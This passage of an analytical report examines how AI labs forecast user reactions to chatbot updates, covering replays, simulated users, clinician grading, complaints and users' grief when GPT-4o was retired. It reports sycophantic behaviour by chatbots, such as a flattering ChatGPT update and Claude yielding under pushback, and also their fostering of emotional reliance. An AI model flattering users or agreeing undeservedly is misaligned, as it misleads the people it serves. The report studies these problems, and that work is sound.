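This also limits the forecast of behavior, because users' reactions shape the conversations a model gets later. Suppose 10% of messages are about emotional problems, and a candidate gives sycophantic answers to 25% of those and 5% of all others. A replay predicts an overall rate of

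0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 5% = 7%.

If the candidate is also warmer, people may send it more emotional messages. If those messages reach 20% of the total, the rate is 9%, even though the model answers each kind of message as it did in the replay.

OpenAI found that changes in conversations caused smaller errors than the test setup did, but its releases may not have changed ChatGPT's manner enough to lead users to have different conversations with it. Simulating several exchanges instead of one didn't meaningfully improve its estimates either. Those experiments were preliminary and measured rates of misbehavior, and they don't show that users' replies are unimportant.

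The replayed conversation also keeps the old model's earlier replies. If those replies were sycophantic and the candidate, like Claude Opus 4.5, seldom changes course once a conversation has become sycophantic, the replay will make the candidate look more sycophantic than it is.

The 20 categories did not include sycophancy or warmth. The closest were encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional beliefs. OpenAI forecast that both rates would be slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, but both rose, and emotional reliance reached three times its forecast rate. The unrealistic setup affected these forecasts too, so the errors could have happened even if users had not changed. Still, the method has been least accurate on some of the behaviors that matter most for an update to a chatbot's personality.

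OpenAI points out that replays could measure any property of a model's replies, so the company could add a grader for sycophancy. OpenAI says its replays can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, but sycophancy is much more common than that. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. At that rate, detecting a change of one percentage point would require about 13,000 conversations per model, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. A replay of that size would probably have exposed HH's flattery before its release in April 2025, but OpenAI could not have learned from it that users would give HH good ratings and then mock it in public.

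### Having a model play the user

To see what happens after the first reply, a lab needs a way to generate the user's next message. It can use a simulated user, which is usually an ordinary language model told whom to play, what that person wants and how they talk. The simulated user answers each reply until it reaches its goal, gives up or hits a length limit.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service chatbots on simulated customers before release. The simulator, Snowglobe, is made by Guardrails AI, where two of the authors work. It takes a description of the chatbot and its tools, plans a range of requests and conversational styles, and generates simulated customers to match. When the chatbot tries to use a tool, Snowglobe returns a made-up result, so tests can't trigger real actions such as reissuing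 a card.

The researchers checked the simulator on four versions of a card-delivery chatbot that Nubank had already released. For each version, automated graders scored 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for faults such as failing to reissue a card. The simulated scores placed the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator with the same information but less planning ranked the best version last.

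Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is weak evidence because it comes from only four versions. Two unrelated sets of four numbers would have a correlation at least that far from zero about 26% of the time.

The simulated customers also wrote too much. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Experts who read 100 transcripts without being told which were real correctly identified the source of 77.

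Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader card-management chatbot and compared it with the old one in a live A/B test. The self-service rate, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human, rose by 4.9 percentage points. Satisfaction rose by 36.7 points, measured as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of critics. Nubank later used simulation to choose a different underlying model. The new model raised the self-service rate by another 8.8 points and left satisfaction about the same.

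The process clearly produced better chatbots, but it is unclear how much the simulator contributed, because the new chatbot differed from the old one in many ways, including the range of requests it could handle. A stricter test would also include releasing a few versions that the simulation had rejected, to see whether they did worse.

Nubank used its simulated customers to keep the conversation going while graders checked the chatbot's work, not to predict satisfaction. The satisfaction scores came from real customers in its A/B tests. This was probably sensible, because simulated users differ from people in ways that affect how they react.

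### Too polite and too patient

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users carry out the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The people were role-playing too, with instructions about what they wanted. GPT-4o, one of the models that played users, differed from them in several ways:

| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o |
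|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated users tended to give all the details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly try something else, while people were more likely to complain. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, so a lab that relied on simulation would have overestimated the agent's success rate.

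Simulated ratings were too generous as well. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its overall scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, one of the reactions a chatbot lab most wants to predict.

Better models did not reliably make better simulated users, and neither did four models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Zhou and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5-mini how real people had behaved. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They caution that the experiment was small and that better instructions might still work.

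This artificial patience could hide sycophancy. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users argued back, so simulated users who seldom argue will rarely apply the pressure that makes sycophancy more likely. Similarly, if simulated users stay polite after a cold reply, the lab can't learn from them that people will find its new model cold.

Simulated users resemble some people more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, an AI shopping assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

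An average can hide such errors. The researchers sorted the tasks into six equal groups by difficulty, based on five simulated runs of each task. The assistant's success rate averaged 50% with simulated users, close to its 45.2% with American participants. But with the participants, it completed 31% of the tasks on which it had always failed in simulation, and only 39% of those on which it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this may be due to chance, since five runs per task is a small sample.

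The choice of simulator also affects the results. Replacing one Claude model with another as the simulated user raised an unchanged assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A lab that switches simulators between releases could mistake this difference for progress.

These errors can affect the product if a lab trains on simulated conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that such training usually relies on role-playing models, whose messages are predictable, cooperative and well structured. A chatbot trained on these messages gets little practice with vague or annoyed users.

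Simulated distress is even harder to check. The customer-service studies measured annoyance about orders and flights, which may have little in common with a mental health crisis. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the language model Kimi K2 followed instructions to play a troubled person. This kind of role-play can show how a chatbot answers delusional messages, but not whether a real person would have calmed down, become more convinced or stopped talking. Ethics rules also keep researchers from checking this with people in crisis.

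### Simulated A/B tests

Some researchers skip the conversation and ask simulated users to choose between two versions of a product. They can then compare the answers with the results of A/B tests that a company has already run.

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 marketing tests at a large online retailer. For each test, they gave a language model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had taken part and asked whether each customer would click on the old and new versions. In 70% of the tests, the simulation correctly predicted which version would do better.

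Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence of any real ability to predict direction. Always guessing that the new version would win would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation leaned toward predicting wins. The original results were also noisy. Hut and Masoero calculate that an exact repeat of each test would have agreed with the first result only 69% of the time, so it is hard to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one from these data.

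The simulation also greatly overestimated the size of the effects. To correct this, the researchers compared simulated and real behavior from before each test and adjusted the simulation to match. In 16 of the tests, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold, making the typical error roughly nine times smaller. But most of the real effects were tiny, so a forecast of no effect would also have had a small error.

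*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Its simulated shoppers picked the winner in 15 of 20 tests that measured clicks and 16 of 20 that measured subscriptions. However, the researchers started with more than 90 tests and kept only those with clear results, and a lab can't know in advance which of its own tests those will be.

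Accuracy also depended on how the shoppers gave their ratings. The simulation was right in 75–80% of tests when they rated the two designs side by side, but in only 40–45%, no better than a coin toss, when they rated each design separately. Side-by-side rating is less like real chatbot use, though, because users normally get only one version.

Both studies also concern designs that a shopper takes in at a glance. A chatbot's manner emerges over many messages, and Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot's extra appeal shrank by more than half in a month. A simulated user who reads two sample replies can therefore predict a first impression at best.

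### Predicting experiments on people

The most encouraging evidence comes from survey experiments, in which people read a short text and then answer questions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would in 70 such experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't have memorized those results.

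Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still get their sizes wrong. If every prediction were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. The 70 experiments were also very different, so a model could raise its correlation by distinguishing texts that affect people a lot from texts that affect them much less. A lab usually has to choose between versions that are nearly alike, which is harder.

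Later work reached similar conclusions. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated participants reproduced the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments but could misjudge their size. They recommend using simulation to decide which ideas to test on people. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tests simulated participants against two field experiments on vaccination. It warns that most of the favorable evidence concerns attitudes in online surveys, and that good average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in any single trial.

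*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Language models read the research plans for 39 papers and forecast the results, generally with high accuracy. They also gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. A lab could use such ranges to decide which updates most need testing with real people.

A lab could test whether any of this works for chatbots by simulating its own past updates and comparing the forecasts with the reactions it recorded. Small updates that never made the news would give a fairer test than HH, because newer models have probably been trained on coverage of HH and could recall the backlash instead of predicting it. The economics study excluded papers whose results were already public for the same reason. A lab that runs frequent A/B tests should have plenty of small updates to use.

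## When should testers, experts and interviews overrule the metrics?

A/B tests, replays and simulated users measure only what a lab has already decided to measure. Testers, doctors and people who read complaints can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did when HH, the sycophantic update, felt off. But their impressions can also be a matter of taste, and a lab that acted on every objection would rarely release anything.

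### How much a warning is worth

Whether to heed a warning depends on how often testers are right and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of a lab's updates are seriously flawed, and that its testers object to 60% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they will object to 30 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. The chance that an update they object to is flawed is therefore

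30 / (30 + 95) = 24%.

Three out of four objections are false alarms, but it can still be right to act on them. If releasing a flawed update costs F and delaying a sound one costs D, the lab should hold the update back when

0.24 × F > 0.76 × D,

which means when F is more than about 3.2 times D. With no testers at all, the chance of a flaw would be 5% and F would have to be more than 19 times D. A few weeks' delay costs users a modest improvement, while a flawed update can reach hundreds of millions of people, so a ratio of 3.2 is easy to exceed.

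Suppose the update also does well in an A/B test. If the flaw doesn't affect the metric, sound and flawed updates are equally likely to do well, and the chance of a flaw stays at 24%. If the flaw improves the metric, as flattery can improve thumbs ratings, a good result is further evidence of a flaw. For example, if 80% of flawed updates and 50% of sound ones do well in the test, the chance of a flaw rises to 34%.

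A metric deserves more weight when it measures what the testers are worried about, so an objection is most useful when it leads to a specific test. Suppose testers think there is about a 25% chance that an update makes the model flatter people, and the lab runs a sycophancy test that 90% of sound updates pass but only 20% of flawed ones do. If the update passes, the chance of a flaw falls to about 7%, and the lab should launch unless a flawed release would do more than about 14 times as much harm as a delay.

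### Testers and early users

Hands-on testers can choose their own questions and follow up on anything odd. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all technical, about this kind of informal testing. 86% of them had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their own work and style.

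Those qualities differ from person to person. The researchers had language models judge answers to programming problems from the viewpoint of different users. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons for a beginner and 88% for an advanced programmer. When the researchers also rewrote the problems to suit each user, it won 94% for the beginner and 82% for the advanced programmer. The preferred model therefore depended on both the user and how the problem was written.

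Real people may disagree less sharply, but the result is a reason to doubt that a few expert testers can represent everyone. OpenAI's testers, who design models for a living, probably don't ask the questions a lonely or frightened user would, and they may find gushing praise more irritating than most users do.

Outside testers can reveal reactions that staff don't have. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that external testers with early access to ChatGPT's advanced voice mode thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. A usage chart would have shown how long the testers talked, but not their growing attachment. The humanlike voice inspired OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being, which it ran with MIT.

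That study also shows how a warning can be overlooked. Its researchers considered reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the researchers weren't sure how strongly to argue for the idea. OpenAI adopted it only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. The critics had reason to doubt that heavy use caused the bad outcomes. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so OpenAI needed much less evidence to try one than to cancel a launch.

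The opt-in "alpha" tests that OpenAI promised after HH would add the views of ordinary users before a release. However, volunteers know they are trying something new and probably enjoy that. People attached to the current model's manner may be the least likely to sign up.

### Clinicians who write and grade answers

Clinicians can recognize a dangerous answer that a distressed user might welcome. For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of models' answers, analyzed responses or advised on the general approach.

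Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones. OpenAI also used automated graders on difficult test conversations and estimated the change in live traffic:

| Subject | Clinicians: drop in undesired answers | Automated tests: answers meeting OpenAI's standards | Live traffic: drop in answers below those standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
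| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians' figures compare the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. OpenAI's headline claim of a 65–80% reduction comes from live traffic, so the clinicians did not confirm it. They found a clear but smaller improvement over an older model.

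The clinicians may also have been partly grading their own work. People from the same network wrote the ideal answers and rated the results, so a mistaken assumption about how to comfort someone could have affected both training and evaluation without anyone noticing. The clinicians judged written replies without learning what happened to any user. Their approval also doesn't predict users' reactions, and some users objected when OpenAI rerouted sensitive chats.

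OpenAI calls the clinicians' 71–77% agreement fair reliability, but some of it would happen by chance. A common correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Take an observed agreement of 74%. If clinicians call half of all answers undesirable, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.48. If they call only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement is 68% and κ falls to 0.19. The same percentage can therefore reflect moderate agreement or very little.

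Two other studies found very different levels of agreement among clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and correctness. Their agreement was only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement was 0.77 on a version of the same measure.

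The form of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviors, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. They were also trained and got feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had a 90-minute practice session and detailed descriptions of each score, but they were rating qualities like empathy, which leave much more to judgment.

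The choice of experts matters too, because experts who share a view of good care can agree with one another and still be wrong. All six of Bentley and colleagues' clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind the test, while Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks.

In Jafari and colleagues' study, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear, while another gave an average of 3.8. Interviews afterwards showed that the psychiatrists had different priorities. One looked first for anything that could directly hurt the user. Another worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third put the most weight on the user's culture.

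These differences could decide whether a lab releases an update that changes warmth. A psychiatrist who mainly wants to avoid direct harm might accept a colder model, while one who fears that people will leave might reject it. If the lab looks only at their average score, it won't see that it has to choose between two ideas of good care. The experts also disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD, so a lab can't assume that experts will agree most when the stakes are highest.

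Clinicians may therefore be most useful before scoring begins, when the lab is deciding what a good answer must contain. Once they have written specific criteria, a model can apply them widely. Bentley and colleagues' automated judge used the same form as the clinicians and agreed with their consensus at an alpha of 0.81. After its October update, OpenAI similarly added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

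### Advisory councils

An advisory council can question whether a company should make a change at all. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers in fields such as psychology and child development. OpenAI had already consulted some of them on parental controls, and their advice affected which controls it built first and the tone of its messages to parents whose teenagers might be in distress. But the company said it remained responsible for its decisions, so the council could not veto them.

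The council's influence soon proved limited. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

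OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely that March, but it is hard to say how much the council contributed to the decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), employees had also objected, investors thought the profit was too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and engineers struggled to keep the model from producing illegal scenarios. The age-prediction system also misclassified roughly one user in ten. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which addresses one of the council's concerns.

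Councils depend on what the company shows them, and they usually discuss plans rather than finished products. They can advise on a message to parents, but they can't tell from a plan whether the message will arrive. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported the results of more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts came. The institute campaigns for stricter protections, so it has a reason to look for failures, but OpenAI can easily check a report of a missing alert.

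### Complaints

Complaints can reveal problems that don't show up in return visits. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They read relevant posts closely to learn how people noticed sycophancy and responded to it.

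Some users noticed stock openings such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic". Others tested ChatGPT informally by proposing a bad business idea to see whether it would object, pretending to be someone else, rewording a question, or giving the same prompt to a rival chatbot. A few of these would work as formal tests, since a model that supports both sides of a question depending on its wording is probably agreeing with the user.

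Users also described reactions that someone looking only at a dashboard would misread. One had learned to skip the compliments and read only the substance. Another stopped discussing personal matters with AI. A third lost all motivation for a project after realizing that their confidence in it had come from flattery. The first would still count as an active user, and the third might have given the flattering answers a thumbs-up at the time.

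Some people valued ChatGPT's validation during trauma, isolation or poor mental health, and a commenter who claimed to work in mental health defended it. Noshin and colleagues argue that a chatbot should adjust its agreeableness to the situation rather than eliminate it. Their evidence shows that some people felt helped, but it doesn't show whether they were better off. A lab might also be able to keep the comfort and remove the undeserved agreement, since an answer can be both warm and honest.

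Such posts are unreliable as a poll. The researchers estimated that 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 10% positive by matching lists of words, a method that can easily misread sarcasm. Their search terms included ordinary words such as "letter", "press" and "political", which can bring in posts about other things. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more technical than the public, and people with mild opinions seldom post.

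Users can notice a real problem but misremember when it happened. One user recalled that GPT-4o had been objective in April 2025 and became too agreeable after May. OpenAI's records show almost the reverse, since it released HH in late April and withdrew it within days. Complaints help a lab decide where to look, but it needs its own records to find the cause.

### Real conversations and interviews

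By reading conversations at scale, a lab can learn about users who never complain and discover uses it hadn't planned for. After HH, OpenAI said it had realized how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Usage totals alone would not have shown that change.

Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance shows how a lab can turn such a discovery into training. Anthropic randomly sampled a million Claude conversations, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found that in 6% of those, or about 38,000, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The sycophancy rate was highest for spirituality, at 38%, but Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, which implies roughly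 1,100 cases.

Anthropic then looked for the causes. People argued back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Overall, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback adds only about half a percentage point of sycophancy, so something else about relationship conversations must explain most of the difference. One possibility, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude hears only one side of the story.

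The company identified typical ways people pressured Claude, such as criticizing its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and invented relationship scenarios based on them. In training, Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well each answer followed the company's constitution, a document that describes Claude's intended character.

To test the result, Anthropic had the new models continue old sycophantic conversations, as it had done with Opus 4.5. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but it pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described elsewhere.

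Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the models. The test conversations came from people who had pressed a feedback button, and those people may not be typical users. Claude models graded both the training answers and the conversations in the study, so they could have missed the same kinds of flattery in both.

Transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. People mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional, in 22% of cases, but others may have had support without mentioning it. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

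Interviews could fill part of that gap. The woman who asked about her sister's wedding invitation could say, a month later, whether she had withdrawn it and whether she regretted doing so. But she might defend a decision that she can't easily undo, or forget how much the chatbot influenced her. Users who agree to an interview may also have had better experiences than those who refuse. A lab could reduce these problems by inviting random users from both groups of an A/B test and asking them the same questions, because most of the biases would affect both groups similarly.

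### Should testers have a veto?

The case against a veto is stronger than it looks from the HH example. People remember the objection to HH because the launch failed. If testers also objected to updates that turned out well, nobody outside OpenAI would know. Experts often misjudge changes too, as Microsoft found when it tested its own ideas. Testers who dislike exclamation marks could block a model that most people would find clearer and kinder, and a lab that followed its loudest users could make the same mistake.

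Letting any one tester block a launch would make this worse. If three testers judge independently, each with the error rates in the earlier example, at least one will object to 94% of flawed updates, but also to 27% of sound ones. With ten testers, at least one will object to 65% of sound updates. A strict grader like the psychiatrist who gave almost every reply a 2 could block nearly every update.

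The chance of a flaw rises from 24% when one tester objects to 65% when two object independently. But independence is hard to achieve, because testers at one company learn the same rules and talk to one another. Testers should record their opinions separately before any discussion, and some should come from outside the team.

A temporary hold is a reasonable compromise. Testers would have to name the behavior that worries them and give examples. Graders would then count how often it appears in answers from the old and new models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. If the new model is clearly worse, the lab can fix it or explain why the benefits outweigh the harm. If nobody can find a way to count the behavior, the lab still has to decide, and it should be more willing to wait when the possible harm is severe and the available metrics might reward the flaw.

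Labs could more easily decide when testers should overrule the metrics if they knew how often their testers were right. A lab could record each tester's verdict before a launch and compare it with what happened, but bad updates may be too rare for the lab to learn much quickly. With five major updates a year and a 5% failure rate, it would release one flawed update every four years on average. The lab could learn faster by secretly including a model it knows is sycophantic, such as HH, among the candidates and recording which testers object.

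## Why did users grieve when a familiar model was changed or removed?

Hands-on testers mostly judge whether a new model is good, but some users care at least as much about the model they are losing. OpenAI learned this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a more capable model and some people reacted as though a friend had died. The company behind Replika, a smaller app, had caused similar grief two and a half years earlier.

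### Replika's early warning

Replika offers each user an AI companion, and roughly half of its users have treated theirs as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay in every country. When users flirted, companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject."

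*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the update, users didn't know why their companions had changed or for how long, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24 Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, covering January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and the share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Three posts mentioned a refund before the change, and 321 did afterwards. Users' mood had not worsened in the same way in early 2022 or after another Replika update, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates is a likely explanation.

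Software did most of the sorting, and its labels were far from perfect. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labeled as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 40, the writer was sad because the companion seemed to be gone.

Forum posts can't show why people felt this way, so the researchers also ran two experiments with users of AI companion apps, 622 in total. Each person imagined an update to their own companion and rated how much they would mourn the original:

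| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | 8 |
| 1 | No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| 1 | Companion turns cold | 51 |
| 1 | Companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| 2 | No change | 14 |
| 2 | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| 2 | Companion can talk to, and love, many more users at once | 40 |

De Freitas and colleagues argue that people mourn because the companion seems to have become someone else. Participants reported this feeling even after pure improvements. Better language skills raised the score for a changed identity from 18 to 46, but raised mourning by only 8 points. A changed identity therefore doesn't seem enough to cause much grief. People mourned more when the change also damaged the relationship.

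The participants were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary update, so their scores indicate the direction of the effects more reliably than the size. Still, a lab could have learned from the second experiment that some users will mourn after an update even if they consider it a technical improvement.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o overnight

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, offering it to every user and calling it the company's best AI system yet in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). At the same time, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a notice period. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes the release notes, which said that old conversations would automatically reopen in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

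OpenAI made the change because ChatGPT's menu of models confused people. Many never switched from the default, GPT-4o, so they missed a year of improvements. OpenAI intended GPT-5 to make the menu unnecessary by choosing a suitable model for each message.

Users began protesting almost at once. Roytburg's (2025) *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes other users who complained because the switch had broken workflows they relied on professionally.

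On August 8 Altman said that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and by August 12 every paying user had it. Free users could get it back only by paying $20 a month, which Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* criticized as abandoning vulnerable people. Altman also promised to make GPT-5 warmer, and that update arrived about a week after the model's launch.

Altman wrote in a post that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Promises a ‘Warmer’ GPT-5 After User Backlash*. He told reporters at a dinner that the company had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade and had not considered the one-sided bonds some people had formed with particular models, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*.

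Yet OpenAI knew such bonds existed. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* reports that Altman said the company had been closely tracking attachment for about a year. Early testers of its voice mode had talked as though they had formed a bond with it, and emails to its leaders in March had described similar feelings. Five days before the launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, which Anthropic had shut down. OpenAI seems to have treated attachment as a matter of users' well-being, not as something that would affect their reaction to a launch.

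### Why attachment produces forecasting errors

A simple model shows how a lab can make this mistake even with good data. Let q be the quality of a model for a given user, and let a be the cost to that user of losing the old model, apart from any difference in quality. The user's reaction to a forced switch is then

(q_new − q_old) − a.

For most people a, the loss from attachment to the old model, is close to zero. Suppose the new model is 5 points better for everyone, and one user in a thousand has an a of 60. The average reaction is 5 − 0.06 = 4.94 points, which looks like a success. But the attached users are each 55 points worse off, and a service with 700 million weekly users has 700,000 of them.

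Many common tests don't measure how users react to losing a familiar model. When people compare two anonymous answers side by side, they judge the quality of the answers without losing access to a model. When a lab tries out a new model but leaves the old one in the menu, attached users can switch back, so the lab learns only how much people like the new one.

### What does 0.1% of users mean?

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that it had made newer models warmer and easier to customize, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

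*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users could be about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. OpenAI didn't say whether it meant daily or weekly users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so if OpenAI meant weekly users, the number would be over 800,000.

The 0.1% figure also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because the total included free users, who didn't have the option. If, say, one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

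Even a perfect count would not show how much each person cared. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing their companion, their pet, and five other things such as a favorite app, brand or car. On a 100-point scale of how much they expected to mourn each loss, they rated Replika 64, their favorite brand 47 and their pet 75. Time spent with each predicted expected mourning, but the differences remained after the researchers accounted for it.

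The February protest was intense for such a small share of users. During a live podcast with Altman, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's programming interface, where the model was still available. Users had two weeks' notice, but in *Abrupt Termination*, a clinician writes that many people still experienced the retirement as abrupt.

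### What Reddit posts show

In *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and other researchers later compared reactions to Replika's change and the GPT-5 launch. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common.

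Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that such words are not a diagnosis. They also may not describe the effect of the update, since people also wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through an earlier depression.

The percentages are shares of posts, not of people. Reddit users choose to be there and are more likely than others to be heavy users, and an upsetting change can bring in people who seldom post. In the earlier Replika data, posts quadrupled after the update, so part of the rise in negativity may have come from different people writing rather than the same people feeling worse. The GPT-5 launch also changed many things at once, and angry posts about a usage limit would have added to the negative share without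 expressing grief.

The study is good evidence that grief followed both updates and was not limited to an app designed for romance. It can't show what fraction of ChatGPT's users grieved, or for how long.

### What had users lost?

The most popular explanation of the protest is that GPT-5 was colder. If that were the only cause, a lab could have predicted the reaction by measuring warmth and fixed the problem by training the new model to be friendlier.

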